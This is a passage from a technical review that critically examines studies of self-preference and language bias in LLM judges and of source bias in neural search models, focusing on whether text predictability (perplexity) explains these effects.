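| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference between judges | Own judge's support for its family, minus its support for others |
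|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 | −0.4 |

Compared with the other judges, the Qwen and Yi judges favoured their own families by the same amount. In the last column, the Qwen judge looks heavily biased and the Yi judge looks fair because the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly and rated Yi's poorly.

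A little algebra shows why comparing judges removes the effect of quality. Each comparison shares one point between two answers, so a judge's average support for the four families is always 0.5. The support that judge *j* gives to family *c* is then:

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

Here *b* is how much the family's answers appeal to judges in general, and γ is the extra support from this particular judge. In the last column of the table, *b* remains part of the result, so a strong family makes its judge look biased and a weak family hides its judge's bias. When different judges assess the same family *f*, *b* cancels out:

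$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f) = \gamma_{ff} - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f}\gamma_{jf} = \frac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$$

The last step works because the four judges' extras for a family add up to zero by definition. On average, judges gave their own family 6.7 points more support (95 per cent confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). The true preference may be larger because judges reversed their choice on 55.4 per cent of pairs when the order changed. Counting those pairs as ties hides any family preference in them.

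This method controls for quality only to the extent that the judges agree on it. If Google trained both the Gemma judge and the Gemma candidate to value caution, the judge would favour the candidate's cautious answers because its standard of quality differed from the other judges'. Awuni and colleagues therefore added human verdicts to the analysis. Two annotators agreed on 266 of 400 pairs, and accounting for their verdicts barely changed the estimated family preference. Differences in quality that people can see do not seem to explain the preference, though the annotators' modest agreement makes this a rough check.

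### How much of the preference goes with predictability

Awuni's team measured predictability by computing the probability that each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of every answer. The mean log-probability per token was −0.69 for text from the judge's own family and −1.38 for text from other families. These correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4, so a typical token was about twice as probable under the judge when a model from its own family had written it.

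The researchers then fitted a statistical model that predicts a judge's support for an answer from several factors, including whether the two share a family. Before they added likelihood, the family coefficient was 0.299 in log-odds, which means that sharing a family raises an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even comparison from 50 to 57.4 per cent. Adding likelihood reduced the coefficient by 61 per cent, to 0.116, which corresponds to a 52.9 per cent chance. The remaining effect was still statistically significant.

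It is tempting to conclude that predictability causes 61 per cent of family preference. To see why this does not follow, it helps to split the fall into two parts. In a model like this one, roughly:

$$\text{fall in family coefficient} \approx \text{likelihood coefficient} \times \text{likelihood gap between family and other text}$$

The fall was 0.183 and the likelihood coefficient was 0.144 per standard deviation, which implies a gap of about 1.3 standard deviations. The gap exists because a family's text is especially predictable to its own judge, but the coefficient is estimated from all the answers. If good answers tend to be predictable to every judge, the coefficient will be positive even if predictability has no effect on verdicts. Multiplying it by the gap will then make predictability seem to explain part of the family preference. Awuni and colleagues controlled for each family's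 average quality, but this doesn't account for differences in quality between answers from the same family.

The study's data would allow a better test, because all four judges computed likelihoods for the same answers. Subtracting the four judges' average likelihood for an answer from each judge's own would leave only the predictability specific to that judge. If controlling for this measure still cut the family coefficient by more than half, predictability to models in general could not explain the reduction.

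Shared style could still explain why judges favour their own family's text. The analysis controlled for style only with a measure of broad similarity, which misses features such as lists and hedging.

The 61 per cent could also be too low. The first 400 characters are only part of most answers, so they give a rough measure of predictability. If predictability does influence verdicts, a rough measure will usually capture only some of its effect. Awuni and colleagues also point out that the coefficients in this kind of statistical model can change for purely mathematical reasons when a factor is added. The figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the causal share.

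### Self-preference among equally predictable answers

If predictability were the whole explanation, self-preference should vanish among answers that the judge finds equally predictable. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with judges that marked single criteria as met or not met. In LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the criteria were tests that a program has to pass. In IFEval, they were instructions that software can check, such as avoiding commas. HealthBench consists of medical conversations with criteria that need judgment, so the majority vote of five models stood in for the truth. The researchers measured self-preference as a ratio:

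$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of failed criteria that the judge wrongly passes in its own outputs}}{\text{the same share in unrelated models' outputs}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5 had by far the highest ratio, 20.15 on LiveCodeBench. It wrongly passed 128 of the 337 tests that its own programs had failed (38 per cent), but only 1.9 per cent of those that unrelated models' programs had failed. Most judges had much lower ratios, and Qwen3-235B's was 0.83.

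A strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues also calculated the ratio using only tests that both GPT-5's program and a rival's had failed. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5's ratio was still 5.45. But two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. If GPT-5 misread a problem when writing its program, it may have misread it again when judging, and so approved its own mistake while catching its rival's. More reasoning does not seem to prevent self-preference. On IFEval, GPT-5's ratio stayed between about 1.5 and 1.7 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, though the estimates were imprecise.

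The researchers could measure perplexity for nine open models. They sorted the outputs each judge assessed into four groups by how predictable the judge found them, then recomputed the ratio within each group. Only the most predictable group gives a usable result, because a judge's own outputs rarely fell outside it. The researchers also asked each judge whether it had written an output, and compared the outputs it recognised as its own with those it did not. The first column of figures below is a simple average of the nine judges' overall ratios. It is only a rough baseline, because the other columns may weight the judges differently.

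| Benchmark | Average of nine judges | Most predictable quarter | Own outputs recognised | Own outputs not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.79 | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 1.11 | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

On LiveCodeBench, self-preference persisted among the most predictable quarter of outputs, which counts against predictability as a full explanation. But that group is broad, and a judge's own programs may still have been more predictable to it than the others in the group, so part of the 1.48 ratio could come from predictability. The HealthBench result is weaker evidence than its narrow confidence interval (1.01 to 1.06) might suggest, because these nine judges had almost no self-preference there on average to begin with. On IFEval, the ratio in the most predictable group was not significantly different from 1, so predictability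 might explain the small preference on that benchmark.

The difference between recognised and unrecognised outputs was clear on LiveCodeBench and smaller on HealthBench, while on IFEval the two confidence intervals overlapped. But the comparison did not control which outputs a judge recognised. A judge may claim a program as its own because it rates the program as correct, which would also make it more likely to mark the program's failed tests as passed. Recognition would then be a result of the favourable judgment. A judge may also recognise its outputs by how predictable they are. Comparing recognised and unrecognised outputs of the same perplexity would help to separate these possibilities.

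GPT-5, the judge with the largest measured bias, was not one of the nine models, so there is no perplexity evidence for it. The study by Wataoka and colleagues likewise has no perplexity evidence for GPT-4, which had the largest measured bias there.

### Judges that favour others

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found that many judges disfavour their own text, although predictability alone should make nearly every judge favour it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took no other part in the experiment, scored 20 models' answers to 100 questions on a scale from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs of equally good answers in both orders, some with its own answer and some without.

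Bias is measured as how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders, minus a baseline of how often it chose a given answer by another model in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1 per cent of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3 per cent, against a baseline of 42.2 per cent. Of the 20 judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models and three were close to neutral.

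Subtracting the baseline cannot completely remove general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the one that counts, so on average the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever style it prefers. A judge that prefers lists and writes them will therefore still appear to favour itself. The negative results could also have arisen because the two scoring models overrated some models' answers.

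Still, predictability does not easily explain why nine judges favour others' answers, unless those judges found their own answers no easier to predict. This might happen with models that reason before they answer, because the judge later sees the answer without the reasoning that led to it. Measuring each judge's perplexity on its own answers and on others' would test this. Self-preference also varies with the task. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.78 on programming problems but showed no significant self-preference on medical conversations.

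### Telling the judge who wrote the text

Researchers can also change what a judge is told about authorship while keeping the text the same. Panickssery and colleagues tried this in 2024 by swapping the labels on pairs of summaries. On one set of news articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own label, even when the label was false. The swap made no clear difference on the other set, or with Llama 2.

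*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes a more careful version with ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model chose 20 story elements from 200 ready-made sentences, and the judges rated these selections from 1 to 7. The researchers paired each judge's selections with another model's selections that the judge had rated almost equally when it did not know who had made them. They presented each selection once as the judge's own and once as another language model's.

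The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label. The selection's actual source had no significant effect. Six of the ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label and lower scores under the "other" label than they gave unlabelled selections. For three judges, only one of these differences was significant. Llama 4 Maverick scored selections lower under both labels than without a label.

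The difference is unlikely to come from predictability, because each selection contained the same sentences under both labels. A label can slightly change the probability a model assigns to the words that follow, but there is no obvious reason this would raise scores by almost half a point. The experiment shows that a claim of authorship alone can change a verdict, but not that judges identify the author of an unlabelled text.

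The researchers also take the test without labels as evidence against the perplexity explanation. Each model had a recognisable taste in story elements, and a simple classifier could tell which of the ten had made a selection 50.7 per cent of the time. They argue that a judge should therefore have found its own selections the most familiar and favoured them, but they found no such preference after controlling for quality. This argument is weaker because all the models chose from the same sentences and the researchers shuffled the order, so a judge's own selections may have been hardly more predictable to it than the rest. In that case, self-preference should disappear even if familiar wording causes it.

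The label effect also appeared with 90 research proposals, after another model had rewritten them in a uniform style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.20 and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. Labels can therefore raise some scores while lowering others. It would be sensible to leave authorship out of a judge's prompt, especially when a model reviews its own drafts.

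### What judge panels repair

A common remedy for self-preference is to combine the verdicts of several judges from different families, which reduces the influence of any one judge's peculiarities. When Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of five judges, the ratio for GPT-5's programs fell from 20.15 to 4.18, and the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs fell from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, where the judges showed less self-preference to begin with, none of the individual changes was significant.

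A panel's membership can affect which candidate wins. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel of four families with panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates, and the outcome differed in 18.5 per cent of comparisons. Some of these differences may reflect ordinary disagreement between judges. Using only the Gemma judge changed 58.3 per cent of outcomes, but that judge mostly picked whichever answer came first.

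A balanced panel of judges still puts models from families outside the panel at a disadvantage. If a judge gives its own family 6.7 points more than other judges do, and it has a quarter of the votes, that family gains about 1.7 points. These gains roughly cancel out among the four families on the panel, but a model from a fifth family gets no such gain. This could change close rankings. In one snapshot of the top ten models on AlpacaEval, a popular leaderboard, Awuni's team found a typical gap of 1.09 points between neighbours, though the leaderboard measures success somewhat differently.

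Panels also cannot correct biases that all their members share. Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that every model had failed, where judges can agree more often than chance only by making the same mistakes. They found that the five judges did agree more often than chance. A mixed panel should weaken a preference for predictable text if each judge favours text that is especially predictable to itself, but averaging the verdicts will leave the preference in place if all the judges favour plain, standard phrasing because it is predictable to any language model.

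Other remedies change how a single judge works. Some researchers have tried to suppress self-preference by altering a model's internal activity. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices. The method reduced self-preference by 31.5 per cent on average. It may work by stopping one attractive feature from deciding the whole comparison, whether that feature is predictable wording or a familiar layout.

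Treating a panel's verdict as the truth can also hide its members' biases. On HealthBench, the five-model vote used as the truth included GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. GPT-oss-120B's ratio against this vote was 1.00, which suggests no self-preference. When Pombal and colleagues left OpenAI's models out of the vote, the ratio rose to 1.26.

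## English against other languages: is language bias a perplexity effect?

Language models are trained on far more English than Yoruba, so they usually predict English text more easily. A judge that favours predictable text should therefore favour an answer in English over the same answer in Yoruba, and what looks like language bias could be a perplexity effect. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Fairness or Fluency?* and concluded that perplexity explains only part of the bias. Translation changes every word of an answer while largely keeping its meaning, which synonyms and paraphrases cannot do, but it also makes perplexity harder to compare.

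### Right and wrong answers in two languages

The questions came from MMMLU, a multiple-choice test on 57 subjects that professional translators had put into 14 languages, from French and Chinese to Swahili and Yoruba. Zhou's team dropped questions whose options were not in any particular language, such as bare formulas, which left 11,478. They paired each right answer with one wrong option, with one of the two in English and the other in another language. Seven judges had to reply with only "1" or "2", and the prompt told them to ignore the language of the answers. All the judges except GPT-5.1 saw each pair in both orders.

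The right answer was in English in one version of each question and in the other language in another version, which gives a simple measure of bias:

$$\text{English preference} = \text{accuracy when English is right} - \text{accuracy when the other language is right}$$

Suppose a judge can identify the right answer to 70 per cent of the questions and picks the English answer 80 per cent of the time on the rest. It will be right in 94 per cent of cases when the right answer is in English and 76 per cent when it is not, a preference of 18 points. If it could identify 90 per cent of the answers and still picked English 80 per cent of the time on the rest, the preference would be only 6 points. The measure therefore depends on how often the judge can identify the answer as well as how strongly it favours English when it can't. Unlike the self-preference score that Wataoka's team used, though,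 it should be zero for a fair judge, because the right answers are known and are equally often in each language.

Most judges favoured English answers when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, Aya-Expanse-32B still almost always favoured the English answer, but M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained to judge in many languages, almost always favoured the answer in the other language. M-Prometheus may favour answers in the language of the question, which would fit the perplexity explanation, since a reply is more predictable when it doesn't switch languages.

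Other judges show no preference for English. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, had four newer models compare a good English answer with its Chinese translation and allowed them to call a tie. They called one in 82 to 98 per cent of cases. When they chose, all four picked Chinese more often than English. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, picked Chinese in 15.0 per cent of cases and English in 2.6 per cent. Yet all four judged most accurately when the whole comparison was in English. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 78.8 per cent in English and 72.8 in Chinese, with half credit for ties. A judge can therefore be less accurate in a language without being biased against it. Yin's result may not extend to languages with much less training text than Chinese, and the model that translated the answers may also have polished their wording.

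### Putting the answers into the judge's style

To test whether perplexity explained the preference, Zhou and colleagues needed each answer's perplexity under the judge. Measuring it directly would have been misleading, because multiple-choice options are often fragments, whereas a chat model tends to reply in a full sentence, perhaps starting with "The answer is". The model would assign the fragment a low probability because of its form, even if its own reply would have given the same answer.

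They therefore began by asking the judge the question without the options. GPT-4.1 then rewrote the right and wrong options in the style of the judge's reply and marked the words that carried the answer. Finally, they fed the judge the question with each rewritten option and computed perplexity over the marked words alone.

The two rewritten replies were meant to be identical except for the marked words, so that their perplexities would differ only because of the answers. GPT-5 also removed questions such as "Which of the following is true?", because no one could give the expected answer without seeing the options.

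One of their examples is a question about what it means to call an action intrinsically permissible. The correct answer was "the action, apart from its effects, is morally permissible". GPT-4.1 rewrote this as "the action is apart from its effects, morally permissible, regardless of its consequences", and marked the words from "apart" to "permissible". The new sentence is clumsy, which may raise the correct answer's perplexity. The marked words also include "morally permissible", which appears in the wrong answer too, so averaging over the marked words reduces the difference between the two answers.

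The judge chose between the original options, not these sentences, so the analysis relates its preference for one text to the perplexity of another. Zhou's team acknowledge that some mismatch in style and phrasing remained and that there were too many rewritten answers to check by hand. The rewriting was probably worse in Yoruba than in French, because GPT-4.1 was trained on much less Yoruba.

The method may also miss the unpredictability of switching languages. A Yoruba answer to an English question is surprising partly because the language changes. In a rewritten reply, the words before the marked ones are usually already in Yoruba, so the measurement starts after the switch. If the switch counts against the answer, the analysis will attribute its effect to language rather than perplexity.

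### Perplexity alone, then perplexity with language

Zhou's team measured preference as the difference between the log-probabilities that the judge gave to the two choices, and compared this with the difference in log-perplexity between the two answers. In the comparisons they plotted for M-Prometheus-14B, with English and Chinese answers, the correlation was about −0.3 to −0.4. The judge tended to prefer the more predictable answer, but perplexity accounted for only 9 to 16 per cent of the variation in its preferences. At the same difference in perplexity, it also favoured an English answer more strongly when the alternative was in Chinese than when both were in English.

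To measure what language adds, they fitted two regressions. The first predicts the preference *y* from the difference in log-perplexity alone. The second also gives each language pair its own constant:

$$y = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 \Delta ppl$$

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \Delta ppl + \sum_{n} \gamma_n \mathbb{1}(l = n)$$

The last term adds γ for language *n* when the pair contains an answer in that language. Each regression has an R², the share of the variation in preference that it explains. If the first explained 12 per cent and the second 20, language would have added 8 percentage points. This comparison attributes any variation that perplexity and language could both explain to perplexity. If Yoruba answers are both less predictable and less popular, for example, language is credited only with the variation that perplexity leaves unexplained.

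Language explained the most extra variation for Yoruba and other languages with little training text, and much less for Chinese. Zhou's team show these amounts in bar charts without printed values, so only the order is clear. Their significance tests give little indication of size, because in a test of one language with 10,000 comparisons, explaining an extra 0.1 per cent of the variation would be enough for a significant result.

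The published breakdowns cover only M-Prometheus-14B, Llama-3.3-70B, Aya-Expanse-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the finding that language matters beyond perplexity rests on four of the seven judges. The other three are Qwen3-235B-A22B, Prometheus2-8x7B and GPT-5.1, the closed commercial model. Closed commercial models are also missing from the studies of self-preference.

### How noise can look like language bias

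Noise in the perplexity measurements would make language seem more important than it is. Suppose that language has no effect of its own and preference depends only on true log-perplexity, with a slope of β. Let *G* be the average gap in log-perplexity between English answers and those in another language. Let *r* be the share of the measured variation within a language that reflects real differences, with the rest being random error. The regression will then find a language effect anyway:

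$$\gamma = (1 - r)\,\beta\, G$$

Noise in measured perplexity flattens the estimated regression slope, so perplexity explains only part of the difference between the languages and the rest appears in the language term. If *r* is 0.6, 40 per cent of an effect caused entirely by perplexity will appear to come from language.

The false language effect also grows with the perplexity gap between languages. If Yoruba answers were four times as far from English in perplexity as Chinese ones, their false effect would be four times as large at the same level of noise. Noisy measurements of a pure perplexity effect could therefore also produce the larger contribution of language for Yoruba, which Zhou's team take as evidence of a bias beyond perplexity. They recognise that noise could lower the R² of the first regression and inflate the test statistic for language, but they do not estimate by how much.

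The language bias that remains after adjusting for perplexity is weak evidence here for the same reason as in the study of family preference, where some of the preference also remained after adjusting for likelihood. The result shows that perplexity, as Zhou's team measured it, cannot account for language bias, but it doesn't show how much a better measure would explain.

### Different scripts, different tokens

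Differences in tokenization also systematically distort perplexity comparisons across languages. Models split unfamiliar languages into more and smaller tokens, and the later pieces of a word are often easy to predict from its start. Suppose an English answer has four tokens and a log-likelihood of −8. Its average is −2 per token, for a perplexity of 7.4. A Yoruba translation with 12 tokens and a log-likelihood of −18 averages −1.5, for a perplexity of 4.5. The Yoruba answer is far less probable as a whole but has the lower perplexity. If a judge rejected it for being improbable, the regression would treat it as the more predictable answer and wrongly attribute the rejection to language.

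*Apples to Apples?* (2026) measured this distortion with 50 small models. Each was trained on translations of the same texts in one of ten languages, with one of five vocabulary sizes. The more tokens a model needed for the test sentences, the lower its perplexity tended to be (rank correlation −0.93). The total log-likelihood of each sentence did not correlate significantly with the number of tokens, so the paper recommends comparing totals across languages, provided the sentences mean the same thing. The ten languages did not include Yoruba or Swahili, but the same distortion could affect both.

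Totals can overstate how surprising an answer is, just as averages can understate it. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that splitting words into many tokens, or using a script that needs more bytes, can make a text look more uncertain without adding any meaning.

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026; a different Zhou) had four prompted judges and four reward models score the same answers in 23 languages, one answer at a time. They then ran a similar pair of regressions on the reward models' scores, first with total log-likelihood alone, then with language added. The table gives the extra variation in scores that language explained, in percentage points.

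| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 2.9 | 6.9 | 2.5 | 1.0 (not significant) |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Skywork-LLaMA-8B | 8.5 | 19.1 | 3.6 | 8.0 |

Language usually added a few points, but it added much more for Skywork-LLaMA-8B on hard chat questions. This result seems to support the conclusion of *Fairness or Fluency?*, using a measure that does not average over tokens.

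However, the likelihoods look wrong. For the Llama model behind URM, the average negative log-probability was about 33 per token in every language listed. A model that guessed evenly among Llama 3.1's roughly 128,000 tokens would average less than 12. Dividing each language's total by its per-token average gives about 278 tokens for a Hebrew answer and 107 for an English one, and this difference in length accounts for nearly all of the difference between their totals. For this model, at least, the regression may have adjusted for the number of tokens rather than for predictability.

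### Dislike or failure to understand

The judges in that study also tended to give English, French and Italian answers the lowest scores and Hindi, Hebrew and Greek ones the highest, with a range of about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. Zhou, Resck and colleagues suggest that models score more generously when they are uncertain. Less predictable languages would then get higher scores, which is the reverse of the usual hypothesis.

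But they scored only the answers that people had rejected in pairwise comparisons. *MM-Eval* (2024) had found that judges give middling scores in languages with little training text, marking poor answers too generously and good ones too harshly. A judge that cannot tell good from bad in Hebrew would raise the scores of poor Hebrew answers without favouring Hebrew. In an experiment with only poor answers, this would look like generosity towards Hebrew.

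The same problem affects the regressions in *Fairness or Fluency?*. If a judge penalises Yoruba, its preference should shift towards the English answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. If it cannot understand Yoruba, its preference should shift towards an even split, weakening both its preference for right English answers and its preference against wrong ones. Either pattern would increase the variation that language explains, and R² does not show the direction of the shift. The language constants have a sign, so comparing them between right and wrong English answers could distinguish a penalty on Yoruba from a failure to understand it.

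Two of the four judges in the perplexity analysis, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, performed close to chance in tests involving Yoruba and Swahili when Zhou and colleagues gave them two answers in the same language. This is some reason to suspect that they comprehend these languages poorly. If something other than perplexity affects their choices in Yoruba, it may therefore be poor comprehension rather than bias against the language.

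Judges that reason before choosing might behave differently, for example if they first translate both answers into English. Zhou's team included GPT-5.1 with reasoning in their main tests but did not study reasoning in their perplexity analysis. Reasoning does not seem to make scores independent of language. In the tests by Zhou, Resck and colleagues, Qwen3-32B reasoned before scoring, yet its average scores for the same safety answers differed by up to 1.28 points between languages, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4.1-mini.

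To measure how much noise in the perplexity scores matters, researchers could have two different models rewrite each answer and compute the perplexity of both versions. If the errors in the two versions were independent, the correlation between their perplexities within a language would estimate *r*, which the regressions could use to correct for the noise. Repeating the analysis with total log-likelihoods would show whether the result depends on how the judge splits each language into tokens. If Yoruba still had a large effect after both checks, and the effect favoured English whichever answer was right, the evidence for a language bias that perplexity cannot explain would be much stronger.

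## Search rankings: the perplexity explanation and its challengers

Researchers who study search engines compare passages with rewrites in the same language rather than with translations. They have gone further than most researchers who study model judges by varying the predictability of passages, estimating a causal effect and offering a mathematical reason for it. Two studies from 2026 dispute their explanation.

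### How a search model scores a passage

A neural search model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers (often 768) that represents the passage's content. It does the same with the query, then multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products:

$$s(q,d) = \sum_i h_i(q)\, h_i(d)$$

If the query's embedding were (2, 1) and two passages had the embeddings (3, 1) and (1, 2), the passages would score 7 and 4. The model computes the passage embeddings in advance, so it never processes a passage and a query together. Many search engines pass the top results to a slower model, called a re-ranker, that processes each passage together with the query.

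Developers often start from BERT, an older language model that learned to guess hidden words from the words on both sides. They fine-tune it on queries paired with passages that people have labelled relevant, usually from the public MS MARCO collection. This training raises the score of the labelled passage and lowers the scores of other passages, known as negatives.

### Rewrites that outrank their originals

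Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, had Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts (a collection called SciFact) and 109,739 Wikipedia passages (NQ320K). They mixed the rewrites with the originals, so that every query had a relevant passage in both versions, and compared how well search models ranked each version:

$$\text{Relative } \Delta = \frac{H - L}{\frac{1}{2}(H + L)} \times 100\%$$

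*H* and *L* measure how well the model ranks the relevant human passages and the rewrites, respectively. If only the top result counts, *H* is the percentage of queries for which that result is a relevant human passage. For the search model ANCE on SciFact, *H* was 15.3 and *L* was 24.7, a Relative Δ of −47.0 per cent. All four neural search models favoured the rewrites on both collections, a tendency that Dai and colleagues named source bias. The re-ranker monoT5 had a Relative Δ of −67.3 per cent on SciFact. BM25, an older method that matches the words in the query and uses no language model, favoured the originals by 23.9 per cent.

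Annotators checked 50 queries from each collection and judged the two versions equally relevant in at least 98 per cent of cases. They judged the writing equally good in 86 to 90 per cent of cases, but all three annotators agreed on only about half of these, so the check supports equal relevance more firmly than equal quality.

The rewrites had lower perplexity under BERT, and Dai's team suggested that search models built on BERT-like models can represent such text more easily. BERT predicts each hidden word from the words on both sides of it, so this perplexity differs from the left-to-right measure used for chat models. Dai's team reports the logarithm of the BERT perplexity.

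### Varying the temperature

In *Perplexity-Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) set out to show that perplexity causes source bias. They had Llama 2 rewrite passages at several sampling temperatures. Rewrites at lower temperatures were more predictable, and ANCE gave them higher scores. The correlation between perplexity and score was below −0.8 on each of three collections: DL19 (general web passages), TREC-COVID (biomedical research) and SCIDOCS (scientific papers).

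These correlations look much stronger than any in the research on judges, but each point averages all the passages rewritten at one temperature, which removes most of the variation between passages. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the effect. If scores fell in a perfectly straight line, by only a thousandth of a point at each step in temperature, the correlation would still be −1.

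For each collection, annotators compared 20 rewrites with their originals at each of six temperatures, and nearly always judged the two equally relevant. They did not rate the quality of the writing, which may have fallen as perplexity rose, since high temperatures made the stories in Nik Khah and Bahreini's study less coherent.

### Authorship as an instrument

Wang and colleagues recognised that even small changes in meaning could affect both perplexity and scores. They drew a causal graph, simplified here, with a dashed arrow for the effect in question:

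```
authorship ---> perplexity - - ? - -> score
                    ^                   ^
                    |                   |
                 meaning ----------> relevance
```

To estimate the effect of perplexity, the researchers used authorship as an instrumental variable. An instrument has to change the suspected cause, be unrelated to the confounders and affect the outcome only through the suspected cause. Authorship changes perplexity, and since every passage has a version by each author, meaning should be about the same for both.

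The estimate takes two regressions. In the first, authorship *S* (1 for a rewrite, 0 for an original) predicts perplexity *P*. In the second, the predicted perplexity predicts the search model's score *R*:

$$P = \beta_1 S + \text{error}, \qquad R = \beta_2 \hat{P} + \text{error}, \qquad \text{where } \hat{P} = \hat{\beta}_1 S$$

Because authorship has only two values, the result is equivalent to a simple ratio:

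$$\hat{\beta}_2 = \frac{\text{average score of rewrites} - \text{average score of originals}}{\text{average perplexity of rewrites} - \text{average perplexity of originals}}$$

For ANCE on DL19, with rewrites at temperature zero, the perplexity difference was −0.44 and the estimated effect was also −0.44, so the rewrites must have scored about 0.19 points higher. Dividing this advantage by the perplexity difference, as the calculation does, attributes all of it to perplexity. The data show that rewrites score higher, but the conclusion that perplexity is the reason depends entirely on the assumptions about the instrument.

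The table gives the estimates for six search models. Their sizes are not comparable between models, because each model scores on its own scale.

| Search model | DL19 | TREC-COVID | SCIDOCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −9.32 | −1.69 | −2.44 (not significant) |
| RoBERTa | −28.15 | +2.42 (not significant) | −6.42 |
| ANCE | −0.52 | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.23 (not significant) |
| TAS-B | −0.96 | −0.48 | −0.39 (not significant) |
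| Contriever | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.05 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| coCondenser | −0.69 | −0.32 | −0.26 (not significant) |

Ten of the 18 estimates are significant, and all ten are negative, as the hypothesis predicts. On SCIDOCS, though, only RoBERTa's is significant.

The two positive estimates are hard to reconcile with the explanation, even though neither is significant, because they mean that RoBERTa and ANCE gave the relevant rewrites on TREC-COVID slightly lower scores on average. In the top three results, however, Wang and colleagues found that both models strongly favoured the rewrites, with Relative Δs of −48.1 and −33.6 per cent. TREC-COVID has about 430 relevant passages per query, so the average covers many passages that never get near the top. An effect on the average score cannot explain why the rewrites reached the top three.

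### Other routes from authorship to score

Wang and colleagues state that authorship affects the score only through perplexity. If it also has a direct effect δ, the estimate becomes:

$$\hat{\beta}_2 \approx \beta_2 + \frac{\delta}{\beta_1}$$

For ANCE on DL19, a direct advantage of 0.19 points for rewrites would produce the same estimate of −0.44 even if perplexity had no effect.

Rewriting changes more than a text's perplexity, and those other changes could also affect its ranking. Rewrites typically kept about 80 per cent of the original's vocabulary on SciFact and 60 per cent on NQ320K, where they also cut the average length from 200 words to 174. BM25 tended to rank the originals higher, which shows that changes in wording can affect a ranking even without a language model. Neural search models may also respond to particular words, or to a passage that states its subject more directly.

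*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of length using rewrites that were longer than the originals. Its bias score is the human share of the top five results minus the model-written share, with higher places given more weight, and runs from −1 (all model-written) to 1 (all human). With the longer rewrites, TAS-B's bias on TREC-COVID shrank from −0.328 to −0.115, and coCondenser's on MS MARCO changed from −0.020 to +0.032. Most of the biases shrank but did not disappear. The longer rewrites came from a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, so length was not the only change, but the result makes it harder to believe that perplexity alone explains the bias.

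Wang and colleagues found that their estimates of perplexity's effect on scores changed little with the temperature of the rewrites, and took this as a sign of robustness. But their figures for SCIDOCS suggest a problem. If the rewrites affected scores only through perplexity, a smaller perplexity difference should produce a proportionally smaller score difference. As the temperature rose from 0 to 0.6, the perplexity difference shrank from 0.41 to 0.38, but the BERT model's estimate grew in size from −2.29 to −2.46. Multiplying the two gives the rewrites a score advantage of about 0.94 points at both temperatures.

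The change in perplexity was too small to settle the matter. A better test would compare only rewrites, so that every passage had the same author, and would use a wider range of temperatures. It would then calculate how much the score changes per unit of perplexity. If the result matched the estimate based on authorship, the perplexity explanation would be much more convincing.

### The gradient theorem

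Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why search models might favour predictable text. Let *L*₁ be BERT's loss when it predicts a passage's words, which is the logarithm of the passage's perplexity. Let *L*₂ be the search loss, which is the relevance score with its sign reversed. A gradient describes how a loss responds to small changes in the passage's vectors **d**. The theorem relates the two gradients:

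$$\frac{\partial L_2}{\partial \mathbf{d}} = \mathbf{K} \odot \frac{\partial L_1}{\partial \mathbf{d}}$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and every entry of **K** is positive. The two losses therefore rise and fall together, so a small change that makes the passage more predictable to BERT also raises its relevance score.

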